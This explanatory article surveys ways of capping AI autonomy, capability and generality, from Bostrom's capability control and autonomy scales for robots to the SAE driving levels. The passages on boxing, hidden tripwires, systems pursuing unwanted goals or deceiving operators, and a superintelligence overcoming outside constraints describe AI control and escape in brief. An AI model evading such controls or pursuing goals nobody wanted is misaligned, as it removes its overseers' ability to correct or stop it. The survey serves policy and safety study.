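# Limiting the autonomy and capability of AI systems: what has been tried, what it costs and whether it holds

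## What it means to limit an AI system's autonomy or capability

Limits on AI systems, also called caps, are rules or design features that restrict what a system may decide or do without a person, or how capable or general it may become. Examples include a traffic law that requires a licensed driver in an automated car and a requirement that a program ask its user before it deletes a file. A treaty against training AI systems above a certain size would also be a limit. Supporters see limits as a way to make AI safer as long as developers cannot guarantee that a system will behave as they intend. Critics reply that the limits will not last, or that their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. People often confuse autonomy, capability and generality, although a system can have a great deal of one and very little of another.

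### Autonomy, capability and generality

Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person's choice or approval. Capability is how well it can perform tasks, whether or not anyone lets it act on its own. A system can have much of one and little of the other. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI systems by level, places the chess program Stockfish in its top class, "superhuman", meaning that it outperforms every human at its task. Yet Stockfish has almost no autonomy when a player uses it to study a game, because it displays a move and the player decides what to do with it. A thermostat, by contrast, switches the heating on and off without anyone's approval but can do nothing else.

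Some definitions of autonomy measure something like sophistication. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook, hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) also finds this definition in later writing on AI agents. By that test a thermostat scores close to zero, because it has learned nothing. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) puts a PID controller, a simple feedback regulator that can hold an oven at a set temperature, at the bottom of its scale. For the study of limits, it is more useful to treat autonomy as permission to act, because an engineer or a legislator can grant or withhold permission but can hardly write a rule about how far a machine relies on its own percepts.

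A program's autonomy depends on what it is permitted to do, which can change with how someone sets it up. If a user connects the chess program Stockfish to an online account and lets it play its own moves, its autonomy rises but its skill at chess doesn't change. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at an intermediate level of autonomy because it chose and carried out its strategy without human oversight, but people still started and ended the games and dealt with technical problems.

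Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform. Stockfish and the thermostat have almost none. Morris and colleagues divide systems into two classes, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and propose a scale that runs from a single speciality, such as one game, to the entire range of human cognitive work. On their scales, a Waymo robotaxi has high autonomy but only medium generality, because it drives itself but does nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, has less autonomy and more generality. It could translate, give advice and write code, but a person had to start each task and check the result.

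In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He argues that the danger lies in this combination, because only a system with all three could replace people wholesale. If he is right, capping any one of them would prevent the combination, which leaves some choice about which to limit.

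In the scheme of Morris and colleagues, greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level a system is given. A company could build a very capable system and still deploy it as a tool that a person fully controls. A cap on autonomy restricts what operators let a system do alone to less than it could do.

### Where a limit can apply

Designers and lawmakers can limit an AI system at several stages of its development and use. They can require a person to approve the decisions it proposes. They can also restrict the actions available to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, and a medical system that suggests diagnoses with one that administers treatment through connected devices. Operators can confine a system to certain settings, such as particular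 roads or a simulation that they can reset. Earlier, during training, a developer can leave out some abilities, for instance by withholding information on dangerous subjects. Earlier still, a government or a company can restrict the resources for training, especially computing power, before anyone knows what abilities would have resulted.

Limits applied where a system is used leave its underlying abilities intact, so they are easy to impose and easy to remove. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the profile of the same underlying model may vary greatly with its environment and the tools people attach to it. A chatbot that can only write text becomes able to take actions once a customer connects it to a mailbox and a bank account. Limits on training are harder to undo because someone has to train the system again. They are also less selective, since training with less computing power tends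 to make a system worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

### The case for limits, and two objections

The general argument for limiting AI systems is that they make mistakes or pursue goals nobody wanted, and that the harm grows with what they can do unchecked. On this view, people should restrict what the systems can do until there is more reason to trust them.

Automated systems have a long record of mistakes. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which rapid automated trading contributed, and automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people. Such systems sometimes act before a human supervisor can react. A machine can also pursue the wrong goal while working exactly as its makers programmed it. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine a machine instructed to satisfy human preferences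 as fully as possible, which might alter people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply. This second danger is more speculative than the first, and much of the argument about strong limits depends on how seriously one takes it.

Harm fairly clearly grows with autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that a system gains autonomy only when people direct and oversee it less often or less firmly. The relation between harm and capability is less consistent. Morris and colleagues expect some risks, such as the incorrect execution of a task, to shrink as systems improve, while mass job losses or the deception of human operators become a concern only at high levels of capability. A cap on capability may therefore leave a system making more mistakes than it needs to. The case for a cap is stronger when a system has the wrong goals, because greater capability makes such a system more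 harmful.

Temporary limits are meant to give safety research time to catch up. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that this research is slow, and that developers who build the next generation of AI before it has caught up may lose control of what they build. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, puts most weight on having the option to slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger, which he calls "building the brakes". But a system that behaves well under a limit may not continue to do so once the limit is lifted. For example, a system that has never had access to money has given little evidence of how it would spend it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that rewarding a system for good behaviour can make it behave well in tests without guaranteeing that it will do so in other situations.

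The most common objection to limits is that they are unstable, because someone always gains by loosening them. An owner who stops waiting for human approval gets a faster and often more profitable system, and a developer or country that holds back may see a rival go ahead. Sotala and Yampolskiy report James Miller's argument that a person near death, whether from illness or on the losing side of a war, could rationally set a dangerous system free if a small chance of rescue seemed better than almost certain death. Where a system could do irreversible damage, one such decision is enough to allow it. Still, this pressure does not prove that limits will fail, and Sotala and Yampolskiy note that many technologies have come under international regulation.

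Limits also give up benefits. A system that can act freely serves its owner better than a confined one, which is why Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that every developer would accept confinement. The lost benefits are therefore one reason limits are unstable. The size of the loss depends on the task. Requiring human approval adds little delay to a decision that takes weeks anyway, but it defeats the purpose of a trading program that decides within a fraction of a second. For society as a whole, Carlsmith's list of possible drawbacks includes a delay in the benefits of safe superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks), a concentration of power in whoever runs the restrictions, and the loss of ground to authoritarian governments. He still supports restraint, but accepts that these drawbacks could outweigh the gain in safety for some real-world versions of it.

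### How the idea entered AI safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered how a developer could get a very intelligent system to carry out the developer's wishes without relying on observing its behavior. He distinguished capability control, which limits what the system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes the main forms of capability control. "Boxing" minimizes the system's contact with the outside world. "Stunting" limits its abilities or the information it receives. "Tripwires" are tests, unknown to the system, that trigger a shutdown if it crosses some boundary. Bostrom also included incentives, which arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating benefits it, though these barely count as limits.

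A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains Bostrom's view that developers must have either kind of method in place before a system becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it might hold a decisive advantage over people. Bostrom also saw a dilemma in stunting, because a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, while a strong one may infer a great deal from very little information. The reading-group guide adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence and leave it to be overtaken by a less careful developer's unrestricted system. It concedes that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

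Carlsmith later redrew the distinction in *Option control*, where he describes an agent's options as depending on both its capabilities and its environment, so people can limit them by changing either. This is close to the difference between capping capability and capping autonomy. Removing a system's network access, for example, changes its environment but not its skills.

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote their survey before Bostrom's book appeared and published it online in December 2014. It covers proposals for society at large, outside constraints on a system's behaviour, and internal designs meant to make a system safe. They found a near-consensus that outside constraints might gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a true superintelligence. The survey also describes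 a scenario from Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel, called "capped intelligence", in which no AI may pass a predetermined level and all of them stay roughly comparable with humans. This is an early description of a general capability ceiling, but it includes no method for measuring the level or enforcing it.

The survey raises two difficulties for any legal limit on advanced AI. First, Sotala and Yampolskiy, following Goertzel and Joel Pitt, point out that no clear line divides narrow AI from general AI, and that attempts to establish one have failed. A legislator who wants to cap generality still has to draw a line somewhere, and a graded scale like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's doesn't settle where, because people can still dispute which grade to choose. Second, regulating AGI requires global cooperation, because a single country that doesn't take part could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sotala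 and Yampolskiy cite nuclear disarmament and climate change as evidence of how hard such cooperation is.

One of their reasons for pessimism is much less convincing now. They wrote that AGI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and would therefore be harder to detect. They mention Anthony Berglas's proposal to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but add that Berglas himself no longer believed it could work. The most advanced AI now depends on large amounts of computing power from a specific supply chain, which Carlsmith regards as a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain it. Leverage over chips makes violations easier to find or prevent, but the states that control the chips would still have to agree on a rule.

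### Four questions for any limit

A cap can fail because it restricts the wrong property, because nobody can enforce it, because it sacrifices too much, or because the people in charge have reasons to abandon it. These are separate faults, and they call for separate questions about each case:

1. What is limited: autonomy, capability or generality, and at which point between training and use?
2. Who can enforce the limit, and how would they know that somebody had broken it?
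3. What does the limit cost, and who bears the cost?
4. What pushes people to loosen it?

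## Scales of autonomy for robots, from 1978 to the present

Setting a limit on autonomy requires a way to grade it. The oldest scale still in wide use comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance, particularly the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build a robot that did such work alone, but steering every movement by hand was slow and tiring. The report set out ten ways of dividing the work between a person and a computer, which differed in how much the computer did.

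### The ten levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens changed the original wording slightly in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), and most later writers use their version. In outline, the levels are as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing among them |
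| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing among those few |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Taking the advice or ignoring it |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation after approval | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Acts on its own choice after a set delay | Vetoing the action in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it sees fit | Waiting to hear |
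| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The decision passes from person to machine between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator approves, so a distracted operator only delays the work. At level 6 it acts unless the operator objects, so inattention counts as consent. Engineers describe the operator as "in the loop" at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6, where the operator watches and can step in. How much control the operator keeps at level 6 depends on the time allowed for a veto, which the scale does not specify. One second allows almost no control, while a day's notice allows nearly as much as level 5.

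The steps are unequal in size. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the machine reports after acting. A rule that moved a robot from level 9 to level 7 would make its conduct easier to check but leave it just as free to act. The machine also gains some influence well before level 6, since at level 3 it has already discarded options that the operator never sees.

### A separate level for each function

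The 1978 list mainly grades how a machine chooses and carries out an action, and covers little of how it gathers or interprets information. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and graded each of these four functions separately. Hospital software, for example, can alert staff to abnormal symptoms, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the pump that delivers the drug. A hospital can automate some of these and not others, so a doctor may receive a fully automatic diagnosis and still choose the treatment unaided.

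Suppose an operator on a ship uses an underwater vehicle to check a gas pipeline for damage. The vehicle's sonar and cameras record the whole pipe without instruction, so its level for gathering information is high. Its software compares the pictures with last year's survey and marks likely dents, but the operator also sees the raw footage and can disagree, so its level for analysis is somewhere in the middle. The vehicle is at level 5 for choosing an action, because it proposes which dents to inspect again and waits for approval. Once the operator approves, it moves to the spot, holds its position against the current and scans the metal without further help, so its level for carrying out actions is high.

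A single number would describe this vehicle poorly, because an average would fall in the upper half of the scale and hide the one point where the vehicle has to stop and wait for the operator to decide. A rule could fix the level for choosing an action and leave the other three functions unrestricted, which would keep most of the benefit of automation. But the functions depend on each other, so if the software fails to mark a dent and the operator trusts it, nobody decides whether to inspect that dent.

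Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a guide for designers. They believed that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them, so a designer should first adjust a proposed level of automation for its effects on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The designer should then adjust it again for how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

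### Scales that take in the task and the surroundings

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an unmanned vehicle three scores. Mission complexity covers factors such as time limits, coordination with others and the presence of an enemy. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference. Human independence reflects how much of the mission the vehicle senses, plans and carries out for itself. Engineers from US government laboratories, the armed forces and their contractors developed the framework over 17 workshops under NIST, beginning in 2003. They argued for a broader measure than human involvement alone, which would place a washing machine near the top of the scale because it needs no human help during a cycle. To obtain the scores, evaluators break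 a mission into small tasks, rate each task on several measures and combine the ratings, usually as a weighted average.

One proposed measure of environmental complexity is the number of moves open to the robot divided by the number of correct ones. In the middle of an empty field every move is correct, so the ratio is 1. If only one move in eight avoids an obstacle, the ratio is 8, and if no move is correct, it is infinite. The ratio doesn't measure how hard the correct move is. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through, so the working group proposed a separate rating for difficulty.

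The group left a good deal unsettled, including what counted as low, medium or high on its rating of the operator's mental workload. Its members also debated whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a military robot if neither needs human help. One answer was that both could have the top score for independence but differ on the other two axes. NIST allows an evaluator to merge the three scores into one index but warns that the result is probably too simple. The group eventually replaced "levels of autonomy" with "contextual autonomous capability" as the name of its central concept.

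Of the three scores, only human independence comes close to measuring permission to act. The other two describe the missions and surroundings a vehicle can handle. Together, the three scores would let a regulator allow a vehicle to act alone on simple missions in simple surroundings but require approval otherwise. The missing definitions would make such a rule hard to enforce, because a manufacturer and an inspector could score the same vehicle differently.

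Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers (2014) wrote their scale for robots that work alongside people, such as helpers for older adults at home. They define a robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can sense its environment, plan and act towards a goal without outside control. Their scale has ten levels, based on whether the human, the robot or both perform each of these three activities. The lowest levels are manual work and remote control, followed by assisted remote control, where the robot may, for example, steer away from an obstacle that its operator is about to hit. In the middle levels, the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out, or the two plan together. Near the top, the robot needs only a general goal, or does everything while a person supervises and can override it, and at the tenth level it works without supervision.

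Two of the middle levels make a distinction that the 1978 list lacks. In both, the robot does most of the work and a person helps when it gets into difficulty. At the lower level, the person watches and decides when to step in, while at the higher level the robot asks for help. Having the robot ask reduces the person's workload, but safety then depends on the robot detecting that something has gone wrong, and a robot that has misjudged its situation may not ask.

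### People who supervise machines

On all these scales, a lower level leaves more control with a person, but the person may not be able to exercise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons for this doubt in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. In practice, people must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

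Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from a machine is also difficult, because manual skill fades without practice and an operator needs time to understand the current state of the process. In plants under manual control, operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation, and the process is probably already behaving abnormally.

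Bainbridge's objection to having people check a computer's decisions matters most for limits on autonomy. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to confirm in real time that each decision is right when the computer decides faster and takes more into account. A cap at level 5 protects against bad decisions only where the operator can judge the proposal. Otherwise the operator has to approve or reject it without knowing whether it is right.

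Her remedies cost money. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She expected the most reliable systems to need the most training, because their operators would get the least experience of trouble. She thought operators had no hope of taking over when a failure develops within seconds. In such cases, she argued, engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

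Thirty years later, Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to test whether automation involves this trade-off. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a higher level of automation, automation of a later one of the four functions, or both. Most of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings that runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical), and then averaged the correlations across experiments.

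| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to go with better results in normal operation and worse results after it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The correlations measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far, so a correlation of −0.34 does not mean that people performed a third worse.

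Six of the experiments compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose the action. The pattern was much stronger in these six, at +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that no intermediate level avoids the trade-off, but that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure matters. Their boundary is lower than the one between levels 5 and 6. A machine that only recommends an action has already crossed it, so a rule requiring human approval may come too late to keep the operator alert. The evidence for the boundary is thin, however, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the −0.90 figure depends on those two.

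It is also unclear whether the trade-off applies to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that 14 of the 18 experiments used students as subjects. In the other four, more automation improved routine performance in one experiment, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. They also tested licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with four levels of automation for the operating procedures. More automation did not change routine performance or workload, and it improved the operators' awareness of the situation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Their full argument is in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019).

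Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the effect, argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that weaknesses in the simulation and the measures undermine Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning's first summary of results does have an obvious gap, because it includes no figure for manual performance after a complete breakdown, which is where the harm should appear. *Impact of Automation*, a study of railway signalling by Balfe et al., has the same gap. It found that workload fell as the level of automation rose, even when the timetable was disrupted, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level, but it did not test what happened when the automation itself failed. The benefits of automation in normal operation are therefore better established than the harm to skilled operators'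 performance when it fails. Bainbridge's argument does not depend on the size of that harm, though, since even an expert needs time to work out what a machine has been doing.

### The case against a single number

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought that levels focused too much on the computer and too little on how the computer and operator work together. It also pointed out that one system may need different divisions of labour for different functions and at different moments in a mission.

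Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues made a related argument in "The seven deadly myths of autonomous systems" (2013). The first myth they list is that autonomy has only one dimension. They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A rover may be able to cross a desert unaided but be required to wait for permission at every ridge. This distinction is close to the one between capability and autonomy, and if a scale combines the two in a single number, readers cannot tell which of them a limit has reduced.

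Some industries tried levels of automation and dropped them. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had started with a strict hierarchy of levels for their pilots. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on separately and in many combinations, which have no single order from less to more automation. Several airlines therefore let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a workshop on automated oil drilling in 2014, a software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

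In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the approach and argues that designers can simplify or refine the model to suit their needs. His opponents, including Jamieson and Skraaning, reply that decades of refinement have not produced reliable predictions. They appear to have the stronger argument for complex workplaces, because the evidence from experts is scarce and mixed.

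The objection has less force against legal limits. Engineers want to predict how well people will perform with a given design, which they cannot do from a level alone, but legislators need a rule that an inspector can check. An inspector can check the rule "The vehicle may not cut into a pipe until the operator has approved the cut" because it names a function and an action, even if it does not help predict how alert the operator will be. A rule that a vehicle must stay "below level 6" would be much easier to evade, since the manufacturer could argue about which function the number refers to.

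### Limits on what a machine can physically do

Engineers can also restrict a machine's actions directly, without changing how decisions are divided between the machine and its operator. Some drones compare their satellite position with a map and stop before entering exclusion zones around places such as airports. Many airliners have a comparable safeguard against stalling, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. On an Airbus with electronic controls, computers normally keep the aircraft a safe margin below that angle even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. The ten-level scale covers neither safeguard, and a drone with this restriction stops at the same boundary whether it is operating at level 10 or under full manual control.

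Bainbridge preferred this kind of safeguard against human error. She thought it better to check the effects of people's actions than the steps towards them, except where the steps must follow a fixed sequence, because the designer then does not have to assume that people will use a particular strategy. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose plans its designers cannot foresee. A physical limit also does not rely on anyone staying attentive. But it covers only dangers that designers can define in advance and sensors can measure. An exclusion zone around an airport, for example, does not protect people in a park where drones are allowed.

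Such limits can fail when the sensors they depend on fail. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the protection against stalling stopped working at the same moment. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, in the kind of takeover that Bainbridge had described as the hardest. They held the nose too high and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

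Owners and makers can also remove these limits. In January 2025 the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, stopped enforcing most of its exclusion zones in the United States. Its drones now warn the operator, who can choose to fly on. DJI said this returned responsibility to the operator and matched the approach of American regulators, whose rules did not require the company to block flights. The software had limited where DJI's customers could fly without giving them any legal advantage, and DJI could change it with an update.

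### How roboticists use levels now

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, relies on physical limits more than on levels of autonomy. Its 2025 revision sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, with less strict safety requirements for the lighter, weaker and slower machines. An inspector can measure all three properties without knowing who or what makes the robot's decisions.

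Researchers still use levels of autonomy, usually in a modified form. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robot research, applies the ten-point scale to the choice and execution of actions, much as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes kitchen robots that people direct with their gaze and brain signals, with three adjustable levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user guides the robot's movement and picks each action. At the middle level, the user selects a landmark and the robot finds its own way there. At the highest, the user only indicates the food or drink wanted, and the robot does the rest. Capping the robot at a low level would leave someone who cannot move with a great deal of tiring work. An adjustable level is also a weak limit unless someone controls who may change it.

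Other researchers now describe autonomy separately for each function. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review of robots that give company, coaching or therapy, examines which kinds of sensing and action developers automate and which they leave to people. In medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things about a clinical robot: what the machine can sense, plan or do; what its software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and is responsible for the result. The 1978 list has no counterpart to the fourth item, so two surgical robots that wait for approval could both be at level 5 even if one needs it from the surgeon in the room and the other from a technician who has no authority to refuse.

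Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) distinguish six forms of autonomy in *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*. They note that using a single term for all of them can make research results impossible to interpret. If people hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot, they may dislike having less control over it, or they may find its intelligence threatening. Limiting the robot's permissions would help with the first worry but not necessarily with the second.

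The old trade-off still shapes factory design. Johnson (2025) builds on the results of Onnasch and colleagues in work on human-centred industry, and looks to intermediate levels, or levels that change with circumstances, to keep workers involved. Onnasch and colleagues had cautioned, however, against simply favouring the middle of the scale. Changing levels also require workers to keep track of who is in charge at the moment.

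Workers interviewed for *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* wanted the robots at their workplaces to have only limited autonomy. The same article explains why employers may want more. A worker has to attend to a remote-controlled robot throughout its task, whereas a more autonomous delivery robot needs orders only at intervals. At each higher level of autonomy, one worker can look after more robots but has less time to notice when one goes wrong.

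## The six levels of driving automation

The best-known scale of autonomy today grades driving systems on six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an engineers' association for the vehicle and aircraft industries, first published the levels in January 2014 in its standard J3016. The current edition, from April 2021, is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helped to write it, and ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent. ISO started a project to replace its text in August 2023, but in September 2026 the 2021 version was still current and under review.

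The levels apply to features, not to whole cars. One car may offer level 1 cruise control, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 valet parking. Its level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on.

### How the levels follow from the parts of driving

SAE International uses the term "dynamic driving task" for everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The term excludes choosing a destination and departure time.

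One part of this task is object and event detection and response, such as noticing a cyclist, working out what the cyclist is doing, and braking or steering if necessary. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, called this the tough part of the technical challenge.

Fallback is the response when a fault stops the system from doing its part, or when the vehicle leaves the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions the system can handle. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop in a place such as the hard shoulder. The conditions in an operational design domain may include types of road, weather, times of day and speeds. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates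 only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The level depends on which parts of driving the system performs. A level 0 feature neither steers nor controls speed on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is level 0 because it acts only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control is level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic. A level 1 feature does one of the two jobs. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a distance from the car ahead. A level 2 feature does both but relies on the driver to watch for hazards. A level 3 system also detects and responds to hazards, so it performs the whole driving task. A level 4 system can always perform the fallback as well. Level 5 differs from level 4 only in having an unlimited domain, which means the system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

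| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to hazards | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shared | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
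| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Most systems on sale are at level 2, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). They include Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot became the first fully certified level 3 system in 2022, according to *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025). Waymo's robotaxis are the usual example of level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them to explain what level 5 would add.

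### One motorway trip at three levels

Suppose a woman drives to another town in a car with a driving automation feature that works only on motorways. On the local roads at both ends, she has to drive, watch the road and deal with any failure. Her duties on the motorway depend on the feature's level.

With a level 2 feature, the car steers and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver must watch the road the whole way. If something falls off the lorry in front, she has to respond, because the system recognises only some hazards. If a camera fails, the system may display a warning and switch itself off, and she must take over immediately. It may also give no warning, so she is responsible for noticing the failure as well as dealing with it. Wendling points out that Super Cruise, General Motors' level 2 system, does not guarantee a warning.

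With a level 3 feature, the system watches the road and she can read her messages, but she must stay awake and ready to take over. SAE International compares this readiness to the way people notice a fire alarm without having listened for it. If a radar sensor fails, the system alerts her, slows down, and keeps driving and watching the road for several seconds while she prepares for the fallback, which she has to perform. Some failures produce no alert. If a tyre bursts, she has to feel the car pull to one side and steer it off the road, but she isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror. Shortly before her exit, the system alerts her again and she drives the rest of the way.

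If she has fallen asleep and misses the alert, she is still responsible for the fallback. The car may stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights, but level 3 does not require this.

With a level 4 feature, she is a passenger until the motorway ends and may sleep, because her safety does not depend on her taking over. If the radar fails, the system must bring the car to a safe stop without her, for instance by moving to the hard shoulder and calling for help. It must also detect mechanical faults that a level 3 user would have to feel. It may wake her before her exit, but if she doesn't respond, it parks the car safely.

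### Why a higher level does not mean a better driver

A level describes how driving duties are divided between the human and the system, not how well the system performs its share. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, whose passengers have no part in the driving, have been at level 4 for decades. Barriers keep other traffic, and often the weather, off their route. SAE International notes that a level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A level 2 car that steers through city traffic may also be more capable than the shuttle, but it is at level 2 because its driver has to catch whatever it misses, even if it rarely misses anything.

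The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what the engineers designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can establish it. A prototype designed for level 4 remains at level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a level 5 system remains at level 5 even if it encounters one road it cannot handle. A legal limit therefore has to specify the duties that define a level, which an inspector could check, for instance by disconnecting a sensor to see whether the car stops safely on its own.

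Level 4 also allows human help. Wendling gives the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If a person in a control centre steers it past with a joystick, the system is at level 3. If that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre, it is at level 4. A person may therefore make an important decision at either level. On the 1978 scale for undersea vehicles, a machine that waits for a person's approval ranks below one that acts alone, but the SAE scale does not make this distinction at level 4.

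The two levels also differ in how quickly a person can take back control. A level 3 system must hand over as soon as the user asks, but a level 4 system may wait, for example until it has finished a tight curve or left a closely spaced convoy that a human driver could not handle.

### The operational design domain as a cap

The operational design domain is the part of J3016 that works most like a limit on autonomy. A level 4 system has full authority over the driving, with nobody required to supervise it, but only inside its domain. Features at levels 3 and 4 monitor their own boundaries and cannot be switched on outside them, while at levels 1 and 2 the driver decides whether conditions are suitable. This kind of limit also restricts generality. The system may act alone because its makers have narrowed the range of situations it has to handle.

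The boundary is easy to define on a map but harder when conditions change. SAE International describes a level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane markings. If the markings fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map and following the car ahead, but if they fade for longer, it prompts the user to take over. The system determines when conditions have changed enough to require this, so the limit depends partly on the assessment of the system it restricts. A system may also cross the boundary briefly during a fallback, because stopping abruptly there could be more dangerous.

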